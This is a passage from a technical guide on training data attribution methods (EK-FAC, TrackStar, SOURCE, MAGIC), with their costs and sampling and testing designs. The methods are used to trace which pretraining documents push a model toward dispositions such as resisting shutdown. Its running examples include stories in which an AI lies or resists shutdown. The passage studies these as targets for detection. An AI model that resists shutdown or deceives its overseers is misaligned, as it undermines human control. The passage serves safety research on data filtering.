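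TracIn's main weakness is that it doesn't account for the training that follows a step. If a document lowers the query's loss early on and later training undoes the change, the reduction still counts toward the document's influence score.

Pruthi and colleagues also argue against the removal counterfactual, because deleting one of many copies of a text changes almost nothing, even if the copies together matter a lot. The Hessian has a similar effect, because each copy adds to the curvature in the direction the text pushes. A story that hundreds of websites have reposted might therefore get a low influence score per copy. The developer should remove duplicates or add up the scores of all copies before concluding that the story has little effect.

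### EK-FAC

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, so methods that use it can't store it. Older methods avoid writing it out by solving the equations in small steps, but they can need thousands of steps, each taking at least as much computation as a gradient.

EK-FAC instead approximates the Gauss–Newton Hessian one layer at a time. Grosse and colleagues apply it to language models as follows:

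1. Run the model on a sample of text. At each position, draw a next token from the model's own predictions and compute the gradient for that token.
2. For each layer, calculate two small matrices. A describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and S describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together.
3. Use the Kronecker product A ⊗ S, which combines every entry of A with every entry of S, as a first approximation of the layer's curvature.
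4. Find the main directions of this approximation and measure the curvature along each one directly from the gradients in step 1. Add the damping λ.
5. Divide the query's gradient by the curvature along each direction. This happens only once per query.
6. Compute the gradient of each candidate document and multiply it by the result of step 5.

The saving comes from step 2. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has about 67 million parameters. Its full curvature matrix would have 4.5 quadrillion entries, while A and S together have about 285 million.

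The method assumes that layers don't interact and that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. Grosse and colleagues also restricted it to the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the parameters, and treated the attention layers as fixed, so their estimates would miss any effect a document has through the attention layers. Step 4 may matter less than the other steps, since Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear benefit from it and used K-FAC, the simpler version without it.

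Because the approximation separates layers and the loss adds up over tokens, the score can be split by layer and by token. For the mining-station story, a developer could see whether the influence comes mostly from the computer's lie or from the engineer's testimony. Grosse and colleagues caution that the gradient at one token reflects the whole passage, and they could learn little from the sign of a particular token's contribution. The split can show which part of a story matters, but probably not that the testimony's influence has the opposite sign from the rest.

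### TrackStar

EK-FAC has to compute the document gradients again for each new batch of queries, because they are too large to store. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, designed TrackStar to compute them once and keep a compressed version. They used it to search a corpus of 160 billion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model. For each document, it works like this:

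1. Compute the loss gradient for all parameters except the token embeddings.
2. Divide each entry by its typical size, which the training optimiser has already estimated. This stops a few extreme parameters from dominating.
3. Multiply by a fixed random matrix to compress the gradient to 65,536 numbers.
4. Correct for curvature with a matrix R, which describes how compressed gradients vary together.
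5. Scale the result to length 1 and store it.

In symbols, with V for the squared typical sizes and P for the random matrix:

G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z) / √V)

I(z) = G(z) · G(q) / (‖G(z)‖ ‖G(q)‖)

The query q goes through the same steps, and the score is a cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1. The method assumes that random compression roughly preserves the inner products between gradients and that the variation in gradients approximates curvature well.

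R is a mixture of a corpus matrix and a query matrix, with 90% or 99% of the weight on the query matrix. Chang and colleagues used this mixture because their queries were facts in standard templates, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country", and the top results tended to resemble the template. The mixture discounts whatever the queries have in common.

If the queries all show the same disposition, TrackStar may discount it. For example, if every completion in the query set resists shutdown, TrackStar may discount that resistance along with the chat format, because the completions share both. This problem didn't arise in the original experiments because the facts in them differed from one another. A developer could avoid it by building the query part of R from neutral conversations in the same format.

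### Normalisation and short texts

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar with and without its parts, and scaling gradients to length 1 made the largest difference. A document's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so long documents tend to have large gradients. Without scaling, TrackStar often retrieved long, irrelevant passages.

Scaling creates the opposite bias. Suppose a story has 100 passages, each with a gradient of length 1. Four point in the query's direction and the other 96 in unrelated directions. The story's plain product with the query is 4, and its whole gradient has length √(4² + 96), or about 10.6, so its normalised score is 0.38. A forum post consisting of one such relevant passage has a plain product of 1 and a normalised score of 1. The story ranks far below the post, even though it would change the model four times as much in the query's direction.

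Normalised scores are closer to measuring how purely a text pushes the model towards the behaviour than how strongly it does so. They also don't account for how well the model already predicts the text, so a passage it has almost nothing left to learn from can rank high. Nor do they penalise repetition. For a query about a language, one of TrackStar's top results was a page that repeated "Sorry, this entry is only available in English and All Languages" over and over.

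Rubric scores usually cover a whole document, and they may differ systematically between long fiction and short comments. Length could then create or hide agreement between rubric scores and influence. One remedy is to cut documents into pieces of equal length, calculate unnormalised influence for each piece and add up the results. Another is to compare only documents of similar length. Normalising never changes the sign of an influence score, so a test based only on whether documents push towards or away from the behaviour avoids the problem.

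### Methods that follow the whole training run

All the methods so far look at the model at one or a few moments. Unrolling follows the effect of a document through every later training step. If something shifts the parameters by a small amount δ before step k, then after the step the shift is

(I − ηₖHₖ) δ

where ηₖ is the learning rate and Hₖ the curvature at that step. Multiplying these factors from the document's step to the end of training gives its effect on the final parameters. Nothing here requires the model to have converged.

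The product also shows why a document's influence depends on when it appears in training. In the two-parameter model with a learning rate of 0.01, each later step multiplies a shift in the punctuation parameter by 0.9 and a shift in the shutdown parameter by 0.999. After 100 steps, less than 0.003% of the punctuation shift remains, compared with 90% of the shutdown shift. Later training quickly erases a document's effect on common features, while its effect on rare features lasts longer.

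An influence can even change sign this way. For example, just after the model trains on a document with the gradient (2, −0.5), the product with the query's gradient (1, 1) is +1.5, so the document makes refusing shutdown more likely. A hundred steps later the product is about −0.45, because only the part that discourages refusal remains. Tice and colleagues' misaligned-AI documents also had opposite effects before and after post-training. The toy model shows that this mechanism can produce such a reversal, but it isn't evidence that the mechanism caused theirs.

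**SOURCE.** Full unrolling needs the parameters at every step. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, introduced SOURCE, which gets by with a handful of checkpoints. It divides training into segments and assumes that the average gradients and curvature stay the same within each one. It estimates these from the checkpoints, using EK-FAC for the curvature. For a document in a segment with K steps, average learning rate η and average curvature H, the shift in the parameters by the end of the segment is proportional to

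−(I − exp(−ηKH)) H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Each later segment then multiplies the shift by its own exp(−ηKH), which shrinks it most where curvature is high.

With a single segment, this is nearly the damped influence function with λ = 1/(ηK), so less training corresponds to more damping. In the example, after 10 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, the interview transcript scores 0.13 and the mining-station story 0.05, because training on the rest of the corpus has not had time to counteract their effects. After 10,000 steps, the transcript scores 0.2 and the story 5, as in the full formula.

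Segments can also be real stages of training, such as pretraining and post-training. In tests on image classifiers trained on one dataset and then another, SOURCE did well at tracing the final behaviour to the first dataset, so it is a natural candidate for tracing an assistant's dispositions to pretraining text. But the largest language model in the study had about 120 million parameters, and no stage involved reinforcement learning.

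**MAGIC.** Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the effect exactly instead of approximating it. Their method needs a training run with fixed starting parameters and a fixed order of data, so that it can reconstruct every step:

1. Train the model and save enough checkpoints to rebuild the state at each step.
2. Compute the query's gradient with respect to the final parameters.
3. Go back one step, reload its parameters and batch, and calculate how extra weight on each document in the batch would have changed the query through that step.
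4. Carry the query's gradient back through the update to the previous state, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the start of training.
5. Add up each document's contributions.

One backward pass scores every document for a single query and takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. The one-query limit is less of a drawback for a disposition than for a list of facts, because the developer can combine all the prompts into a single averaged query. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) is an attempt to score documents for many queries at once.

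MAGIC also requires smooth training, where doubling a small change in a document's weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training recipes are not smooth, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found that the validity of the attributions depended on the recipe. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest treating the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but then the method can't score the documents used in those steps.

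The result is specific to one training run. The mining-station story might have had a different effect if the documents had been in another order. A document value score is supposed to hold for any model trained on the corpus, so it would be fairer to average over several runs, as Ilyas and Engstrom propose for questions about a training procedure in general.

### Choosing a method

Developers can run these methods with Bergson, an open-source library from the research group EleutherAI (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026). It includes MAGIC, SOURCE, EK-FAC, TrackStar and plain gradient similarity. It also accepts queries that average many completions or weight them with a judge's scores.

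Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to full unrolling that the budget allows. In their test on a small fine-tuned model, MAGIC's predictions matched the results of retraining far better than those of SOURCE, EK-FAC and TrackStar, which ranked in that order. They have also used MAGIC to find which of 130 million tokens of fine-tuning text a 7-billion-parameter model learned about biosecurity from, which was manageable because they trained only a small set of added parameters. OpenAI's midtraining experiment used less than three times as much text about AI, so exact attribution may be feasible for value scores in midtraining, even though it is not for a whole pretraining corpus.

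| Method | What it needs | What it assumes | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Final checkpoint | Curvature is equal in all directions | As a simple baseline |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints and their learning rates | Later training doesn't undo a document's effect | To see at which stage a document could matter |
| TrackStar | Final checkpoint and optimiser statistics | Compressed gradients keep the relevant information, and only their direction matters | To search a large corpus with many queries |
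| EK-FAC | Final checkpoint and a sample of the corpus | Layers don't interact, and a small nudge to the finished model is informative | To rank a sample of scored documents for a few queries |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints from each stage | Gradients and curvature are steady within a segment | To separate the effects of pretraining and later stages |
| MAGIC | A repeatable, smooth training run | Effects are proportional to small changes in weight | To get an accurate order in midtraining or fine-tuning |

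## What attribution costs at pretraining scale, and how to sample

Every attribution method in the table above must compute at least one gradient for each document it scores. At pretraining scale, these gradients take most of the compute, and a developer can estimate that amount from the sizes of the model and the corpus.

### The arithmetic

Running a model on one token takes about 2 operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Going backwards through the model to find the gradient takes about 4 more. For N parameters and D tokens, the cost is therefore

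C ≈ 6ND

The same formula gives the approximate cost of training, which also consists mostly of computing gradients. A gradient for every document thus costs about as much as training on the corpus once. With 7 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens,

C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²² operations

An H100, an Nvidia AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. If the software achieves 40% of that, the job takes about 29,000 H100-hours, or a little over a day on 1,000 chips.

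Real attribution runs can take far longer than the formula's estimate. Coalson and colleagues report that scoring 1 billion tokens with EK-FAC and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took 145 H100-hours, while the formula gives about 4. Training comes much closer to the formula. In *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, training a model of the same size on 32 billion tokens took 233 hours on similar chips. That is about 7 hours per billion tokens, a twentieth of the time the attribution run took.

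One reason is that training needs only the sum of the gradients in a batch, while attribution needs a separate result for each document or, in this case, each token. Speed also depends on the software. *dattri-LLM* (2026) presents an attribution library that ran K-FAC and EK-FAC on average 3.8 times as fast as an older library, LogIX, on models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The speedup over Kronfluence, the library that Coalson and colleagues adapted, was even larger.

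Coalson and colleagues cut the time to 7.5 hours. Batching the gradients and using half precision made the calculation about 2.5 times faster, and the rest of the speedup came from replacing the Llama model with one of 160 million parameters. If time grows in proportion to the number of tokens, scoring 1 trillion tokens would take 145,000 H100-hours with the original set-up and 7,500 with the shortcuts. If it also grows in proportion to parameters, the original set-up would take about 1 million H100-hours with a 7-billion-parameter model, 35 times what the formula gives.

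### What large runs have used

Besides TrackStar, two studies have scored millions of pretraining documents with models of 7 billion parameters or more. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) looked for the documents that influence mathematical reasoning. *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) compared the sources of social and scientific reasoning in OLMo 3, an open model with public training data.

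| Run | Model | Text scored | Queries | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 8B | 365 million passages, 160 billion tokens | 5,415 | 5,300 by the formula |
| Ruis and colleagues | 7B and 35B | 5 million documents, 2.5 billion tokens | 80 per model | 73 and 365 by the formula |
| Coalson and colleagues | 1B | 1 billion tokens | Average of 10,000 toxic examples, minus a non-toxic average | 145 measured |
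| Matlin and colleagues | 7B | 5.68 million documents, 10.5 billion tokens | 17,267 in four benchmarks | 37,000 measured, for the whole project |

The figures from the formula are probably far too low, judging by the two measured ones. The 37,000 hours cover much more than attribution. They are in H200-equivalents, and for this purpose an H200 counts the same as an H100.

| Work in the OLMo 3 study | GPU-hours | When a developer would have to repeat it |
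|---|---|---|
| Sorting 1.26 billion documents by topic and format | 8,000 | For a new corpus |
| Gradients for 5.68 million documents | 20,000 | For a new model or checkpoint |
| Curvature estimate | 192 | For a new model or checkpoint, and partly for new queries |
| Query gradients | 20 | For new queries |
| Trial runs and calibration | 1,500 | Perhaps never |
| Making the model unlearn selected documents | 6,000 | For each set of documents tested |
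| Evaluation | 500 | After each unlearning run |

These add up to about 36,000, which Matlin and colleagues rounded up. Attribution itself took just under 22,000 hours, nearly all for the document gradients.

The formula gives about 300 hours for those gradients, so the real run took about 65 times as long. This is probably partly because the researchers used 32-bit precision and batches of 1,024 tokens, both of which slow these chips down. At the real run's rate, 1 trillion tokens would take 1.9 million GPU-hours. Scoring the whole training corpus of one of Tice and colleagues' $35,000 models could cost around $2 million.

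By the table's figures, sorting a document with small classifiers took about 0.02 seconds of GPU time, while computing its gradient took nearly 13 seconds, more than 500 times as long. A developer can therefore score every document in a corpus with a small classifier, but can compute gradients for only a small fraction of them.

Confirming attribution results by retraining may take more compute than producing them. Coalson and colleagues estimate that their project used 1,400 GPU-hours, with 74% going to training models and 12% to computing influence and selecting tokens. A developer who plans a retraining test therefore needs to reserve compute for it before computing gradients.

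### Storing gradients or computing them again

EK-FAC recomputes the document gradients for each batch of queries, so the compute needed for another query depends on how many fit in one batch. Ruis and colleagues could not fit many more than 80, because an uncompressed query gradient takes as much memory as the model. Any query beyond that limit would have required another pass through all the documents.

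Storing query gradients at 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision saves memory and barely changes the rankings. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), the EK-FAC rankings of 100 documents at the two precisions had a correlation of 0.9999. Memory limits matter little when attributing a disposition, since one averaged query is enough.

Methods that store document gradients have to compress them heavily. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one full gradient at 16-bit precision takes 14 gigabytes, and full gradients for all the documents in the OLMo 3 study would have taken about 80 million gigabytes. TrackStar stores 65,536 numbers per document, or about a quarter of a megabyte, and its whole index still took 87 terabytes. Matlin and colleagues compressed their gradients to about 8 kilobytes per document, so their index for 5.68 million documents took 44 gigabytes. They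 could then score new queries on ordinary processors.

Compression loses information. Chang and colleagues tested up to 65,536 dimensions, stopping there because of memory limits. At that size, results had begun to level off for the models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters but were still improving for the 8-billion-parameter model. They also suggest that queries about individual facts, which cover many people and places, may need more dimensions than other queries. A disposition might need fewer, but nobody seems to have tested this.

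Random compression leaves each layer's gradient as a small matrix. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) stores this matrix as two lists of numbers whose product approximates it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) adopted the format, replacing the 1,024 entries of a 32 × 32 matrix with two lists of 32 numbers, or 64 in total. *LoRIF* found that storing a rough approximation of a large matrix is a better use of space than storing a more exact one of a small matrix.

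Smaller files also make queries faster. In one test with 233,000 training examples and 1,000 queries, an older method took 211 seconds, 96% of it spent loading gradients. The compressed format cut the total to 11 seconds, and a curvature approximation that needs less computation cut it to 7. Li and colleagues also applied the method to a 70-billion-parameter model, but only for 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

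Storing compressed gradients is usually the better choice for checking document value scores. The developer will want to try different completions, compare random halves of the prompts and run a neutral query as a control, and without stored gradients each of these would require another pass through all the documents. It also makes sense to store each gradient's original length, which takes one more number per document and lets the developer compute both normalised and unnormalised scores.

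Gradients from one checkpoint can't stand in for those from another, however. Using TracIn with five checkpoints takes five times the compute and storage.

### Small proxy models

The simplest way to reduce the compute needed for each gradient is to use a smaller model. This works only if the same documents influence both models in roughly the same way.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, provide the main evidence that they do. They trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten different training sets, such as text from a single source or documents selected for a particular task, and measured each model's loss on six test sets. Training a 57-million-parameter model took 175 times less compute than training the largest one, yet a training set that was good for one was generally good for the other. This held even on some tasks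 where the small model did no better than guessing. The smallest model, which took 370 times less compute than the largest, was a poor guide to the largest model's results on two of the six test sets, both about answering questions.

These results concern whole training sets, not single documents. Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution directly only on image classifiers. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, attribution scores from networks up to 1,000 times smaller were almost as good as the large network's own scores at predicting how it would respond to retraining. Neither set of scores was very accurate, though (correlations of 0.19 and 0.21). The researchers also used small language models to select pretraining data for the 760-million-parameter model, but the benefit began to fall once the small model took a quarter of the compute.

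For toxicity, Coalson and colleagues computed influence with models from 160 million to about 1 billion parameters and used the results to train the others. Their method lowered a toxicity score by about 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the choice of proxy (the model used to compute influence) changed the final score by at most 0.044. The smallest proxy often did as well as the largest. However, two proxies could select quite different documents and still reduce toxicity equally, so these results don't show that the proxies ranked documents similarly. Toxic language also tends to contain particular words, which even a small model learns.

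*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) found that proxies with a similar architecture worked despite differences in size, but that attribution scores from models with random parameters also showed meaningful patterns. The second finding is another reason for caution, because a model that has learned nothing has no disposition to trace. If its scores agree with those of a trained model, the agreement may reflect only shared vocabulary.

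Small proxy models could be particularly unreliable for attributing dispositions. In Grosse and colleagues' shutdown example, the top-ranked passages for the largest model matched the query's meaning, while those for the smallest matched only its wording. Chang and colleagues also found that as models grew, the top-ranked documents for a factual query were more likely to state the fact.

The proxy should therefore be large enough to show the disposition. The developer can also test the proxy by scoring a few thousand documents with both models and comparing the rankings. At the speed of the OLMo 3 study, 2,000 documents would take about 7 GPU-hours with the larger model. The developer should compare rankings within each band of value scores as well as across the whole set, since a proxy might distinguish stories about AI from recipes without distinguishing stories that encourage resistance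 from those that discourage it.

### Prefiltering by word search

Another way to reduce computation is to search the corpus for promising documents and compute gradients only for those. Searching text is feasible at full scale. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that matches a model's responses word for word against all of its training data, 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. BM25, a common formula for ranking documents, gives more credit for shared words that are rare.

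Documents that share words with a query are often not the ones that influence the model. Chang and colleagues took the top ten documents for each factual query, trained the finished model for one step on each and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. On average, the probability rose by 0.83 percentage points for BM25's documents and 2.11 points for TrackStar's, even though BM25 was much better at finding passages that stated the fact.

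Searching with text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage, did not help. The documents it found raised the probability by only 0.54 points. Embeddings also take up a lot of storage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compressed each embedding from 4,096 bytes to 64, and its pretraining index still took 808 gigabytes.

A word search for documents about shutdown would keep a help page on switching off a laptop and drop a story about a soldier who accepts being relieved of command. It would probably also have dropped Grosse and colleagues' passage about the man in the desert.

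Prefiltering is even less suitable for checking value scores than for finding influential documents. If every document in the sample contains words about AI and shutdown, the developer can't estimate how influential other documents are or how often the score misses an influential one. The developer would do better to include the search's top results as one group in a larger sample.

### Random samples

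A random sample avoids this bias. Ruis and colleagues drew their 5 million documents from every batch of pretraining, so that the sample resembled the training data as a whole. This would not have suited Matlin and colleagues, who wanted to compare 576 combinations of topic and format. The most common combination had over 100,000 times as many documents as the rarest, and in a proportional sample of the size they used, 426 combinations would have had fewer than 10,000 documents. They instead took 10,000 documents from each combination, or every document in combinations that had fewer.

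A random sample of 1% of a corpus contains, on average, only one of its 100 most influential documents. How much this matters depends on the behaviour. Ruis and colleagues found that influence varied more between documents for factual questions than for reasoning questions, so chance played a bigger part in whether a sample contained the important ones. It is not known whether dispositions are more like factual questions or reasoning questions in this respect. But to check a value score, the developer needs to know how influence varies with the score, which doesn't require finding the single most influential document.

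Scoring only part of each document is also a form of sampling, and it can conflict with the value score, so the judge and the attribution method should use the same text. Ruis and colleagues used pieces of 512 tokens. If the developer kept only the first 512 tokens of the mining-station story, the gradient might cover the computer's lie but not the engineer's testimony, while the judge's score of −3 reflects both.

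### A sample stratified by value score

A stratified sample divides the corpus into groups and draws a chosen number of documents at random from each. For checking value scores, the groups should be bands of the score. The sample must include both extremes, because a score that correctly identifies harmful documents might still be wrong about beneficial ones. It must also include the middle, to find influential documents that the score has missed.

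Suppose a developer has scored a corpus of 500 million documents with the rubric from the mining-station example, which gives totals from −6 to +6. Documents that don't mention AI form a separate group, because a score of 0 should mean that a text is neutral about AI, not that the rubric doesn't apply. The developer has enough compute to calculate gradients for at most 200,000 documents. The numbers in this example are invented.

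| Value score | Documents in corpus | In a simple random sample | In the stratified sample | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −3 | 100,000 | 40 | 40,000 | 2.5 |
| −2 or −1 | 900,000 | 360 | 30,000 | 30 |
| 0 | 9,000,000 | 3,600 | 30,000 | 300 |
| +1 or +2 | 900,000 | 360 | 30,000 | 30 |
| +3 to +6 | 100,000 | 40 | 40,000 | 2.5 |
| No AI | 489,000,000 | 195,600 | 30,000 | 16,300 |

The weight is the number of documents in the corpus that each sampled document represents:

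w_h = N_h / n_h

where N_h is the number of documents of group h in the corpus and n_h the number in the sample.

The developer now estimates each document's influence on resisting shutdown and counts the documents whose influence exceeds a threshold fixed in advance. Multiplying each count by the weight gives an estimate for the corpus.

| Value score | Influential documents in sample | Share of group | Estimated number in corpus |
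|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −3 | 4,800 | 12% | 12,000 |
| −2 or −1 | 1,500 | 5% | 45,000 |
| 0 | 600 | 2% | 180,000 |
| +1 or +2 | 450 | 1.5% | 13,500 |
| +3 to +6 | 1,600 | 4% | 4,000 |
| No AI | 30 | 0.1% | 489,000 |
| Total | 8,980 | | 743,500 |

Without weights, the developer would conclude that 4.5% of documents are influential. The weighted estimate is 743,500 out of 500 million, or 0.15%. More than half of the influential documents in the sample have scores of −3 or below, but by the weighted estimate, these make up only 1.6% of the influential documents in the corpus, and about two thirds of the corpus's influential documents don't mention AI. Filtering out everything with a score of −3 or below would therefore leave nearly all the influential documents in place, even though documents with such scores are unusually likely to be influential.

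Weighting had a similar effect in the OLMo 3 study. When Matlin and colleagues weighted their results by the number of tokens in each group, no group's influence changed sign, but different groups contributed the most to the total. For social reasoning, the largest contributors were then common technical texts and tutorials instead of the rare group with the highest average influence.

The corpus-wide estimate is less certain than the size of the sample suggests. For the estimated share p, the standard error is

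SE(p) = √( Σ_h (N_h/N)² p_h (1 − p_h) / n_h )

where N is the size of the whole corpus and p_h the share of influential documents in group h. In this example it corresponds to about 90,000 documents, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 570,000 to 920,000. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 30 influential documents that don't mention AI, because each represents 16,300 others.

A simple random sample of the same size would estimate the corpus-wide number about twice as precisely, with a standard error of 43,000. But it would contain only 40 documents with scores of −3 or below, about 5 of them influential. The 95% margin of error for the influential share of that group (12%) would be about 10 percentage points, compared with 0.3 in the stratified sample. Since the purpose is to compare documents with different scores, the stratified sample is the better choice. If the developer also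 wants a good corpus-wide estimate, they can sample 90,000 documents from the last group instead of 30,000, which would reduce the standard error to about 52,000.

At the speed of the OLMo 3 study, the gradients for 200,000 documents would take about 700 GPU-hours, and the curvature estimate about 200 more. Scoring all 500 million documents would take some 3,200 hours with classifiers like those of Matlin and colleagues, and far more with a large language model as judge. If having the judge score every document takes too much compute, the developer can form the groups with a small classifier and have the judge score only the sampled documents. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate, because its mistakes don't bias the weights, which depend only on how many documents it put in each group and how many of those the developer drew at random. Its mistakes do make the groups less distinct and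 the estimates less precise.

The weights may also need to reflect repetition. OLMo 3's training mix contains about 3.9 billion documents, but only 1.26 billion are distinct, because its developers repeated text they considered high-quality. Matlin and colleagues removed the copies before sampling. To estimate what share of the training text, counting repeats, was influential, the developer should multiply each document's weight by the number of times it appeared and by its length in tokens.

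## Testing the estimator on documents whose effect is known

When a document's value score and its estimated influence disagree, the estimator may be wrong. A developer can't rule this out without testing the estimator on documents whose effect on a model they already know.

An estimator can fail because it approximates its target badly, or because its target differs from the effect of retraining, as Bae and colleagues found for influence functions. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) recommends distinguishing these two problems. Either one is enough to spoil a check of value scores, so the developer should test the estimates against what happens when they train without the documents.

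### The procedure

A known-answer test has five steps:

1. Choose a trait and a set of documents that carry it. The developer can mark documents already in the corpus or write new ones and insert them.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the marked documents.
3. Measure the trait in both models, and continue only if it is clearly weaker in the second.
4. Run attribution on the first model over a pool that mixes the marked documents with many others.
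5. Count how many of the top-ranked documents are marked.

The usual measure for the last step is precision at k, the share of the k most influential documents that have the property. A random ranking would have a precision equal to the share of the whole pool that has the property. If that share is 1%, a precision of 30% is 30 times chance.

Without step 3, this test would be an ordinary search task: an estimator could pass by finding documents that look like the query, whether or not the model learned anything from them.

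### Grammar and facts

Sindlinger and colleagues appear to be the first to have run this test systematically on pretraining data. They trained GPT-2-type models with 125 million or 356 million parameters on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and freely licensed text. For facts, they also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

The traits were four points of English grammar and a set of facts about pairs of names, such as Warsaw and Poland. For grammar, a model had to give the correct sentence in a pair a higher probability than the incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%. For facts, it had to rank the right answer first among up to 60 candidates in three phrasings, so guessing would score close to zero. The table gives accuracy for the largest Common Corpus models and the Wikipedia model.

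| Trait | Correct and incorrect example | Full corpus | Without the marked sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% |
| Negative polarity words | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% |
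| Facts, Common Corpus | | 18.8% | 15.1% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | | 20.5% | 17.3% |

Facts were hard to remove. The researchers deleted every sentence that contained both names, and sentences with only one if that name was not too common. Accuracy still fell by less than 4 points.

They then ran attribution only for queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. The pool contained about 5 million sentences, and the ranking used the difference in influence between the correct and the incorrect sentence. These are the precisions at 10 for the grammar queries:

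| Trait | Queries | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Negative polarity words | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Word order in questions | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC was best on all four. On facts, TrackStar did best and K-FAC came close, but no method exceeded 35% on Common Corpus or 26% on Wikipedia.

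The word-search formula BM25 scored 100% on reflexive pronouns and did about as well as K-FAC on question order, but it did worse than the best attribution method on everything else. Its perfect score means little, because the two sentences in a reflexive pair differ only in the pronoun and the researchers had marked sentences by looking for such pronouns.

K-FAC's successes also depended heavily on shared words. Among the marked sentences it found for the largest model, 96% of those about reflexives contained the same pronoun as the query, and 99% of those about questions contained the same question word. Only 79% of those about negative polarity words shared the query's word, so K-FAC sometimes connected "anymore" with "ever" or "at all". Connecting texts that use different words matters much more for value scores than for grammar rules, since two texts can express the same attitude with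 no important word in common.

The results for reflexives and question order also support this conclusion. Precision was only slightly lower on queries that had not met the condition in step 3, so the estimator was finding similar sentences whether or not the model's answer depended on them.

Step 3 was noisy because the researchers trained each model only once. The full model beat the filtered one on 354 reflexive pairs and lost on 103. For facts, it had 52 wins and 30 losses on Common Corpus, and 261 wins and 158 losses on Wikipedia. Some of the losses could be real effects of filtering, since removing sentences can make a wrong answer such as "Warsaw" less likely for other capitals. But many of the queries may have qualified by chance, which would lower the measured precision.

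Errors in the marking also matter. When the researchers checked their question-order filter by hand, they found that only 62% of the sentences it flagged had the right structure, and that it missed 38% of the sentences with that structure.

### Influential sentences that were only indirectly relevant

Most of the unmarked sentences in K-FAC's top ten for grammar were still related to the rule. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", because in both sentences a masculine word refers back to the boy.

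Indirect evidence was even more common for facts. In the Wikipedia model, only 19% of the top ten sentences contained both names, while 66% contained one. Some had neither name but used the same relation, such as "capital of". About 22% were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the fragments on scaling gradients to length 1, which favours short texts.

The fragments may be artefacts, but the other sentences are not necessarily mistakes. A model that often reads about Paris may become more likely to answer "Paris" to any question about a capital. Sindlinger and colleagues describe concurrent work by Dai and colleagues on 15 grammatical phenomena, in which removing the most influential sentences that the filters had not matched lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. At least some of the apparent misses were therefore real influences,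 and precision at 10 understates how well the estimator works.

Chang and colleagues found a similar gap between stating a fact and teaching it. They tested TrackStar on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, with labels showing which ones supported each fact, in addition to searching a web corpus. The last column of the table gives the results of the same one-step training check they used for web text.

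| How the sentences were chosen | Facts with a supporting sentence in the top ten | Average rise in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset labels | All | 0.52 |
| BM25 | 77% | 0.41 |
| TrackStar | 50% | 0.90 |

The sentences TrackStar retrieved changed the model more than the labelled ones did. In the web search, one top result for a question about where Alemayehu Shumye died was a page about another man called Alemayehu. It doesn't mention Shumye's death, but it could teach the model to associate the name with Ethiopia. Other results were plainly irrelevant, such as a podcast page for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

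The one-step check takes little compute, but it favours gradient methods. It measures the effect of a small step from the final parameters, which is close to what those methods estimate. It can't show whether the model would have lacked the knowledge if it had been trained without the sentence.

The size of the pool also matters. TRAK, an older gradient method, did reasonably well when it ranked each fact's supporting sentences against only 300 others, with a mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first supporting sentence) of 0.401. With all 19.6 million sentences in the pool, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.001. A developer who plans to rank 200,000 documents should therefore not test the estimator on a pool of a few hundred.

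### Documents that look alike but teach the opposite

A value score has to distinguish a story in which an AI resists shutdown from one in which it accepts shutdown. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran the closest published test of whether attribution can do this in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods. They mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations, confirmed that fine-tuning on the mixture made models less safe, and used other unsafe examples as the query. In a harder version, the harmless data included safe answers to toxic prompts, such as refusals.

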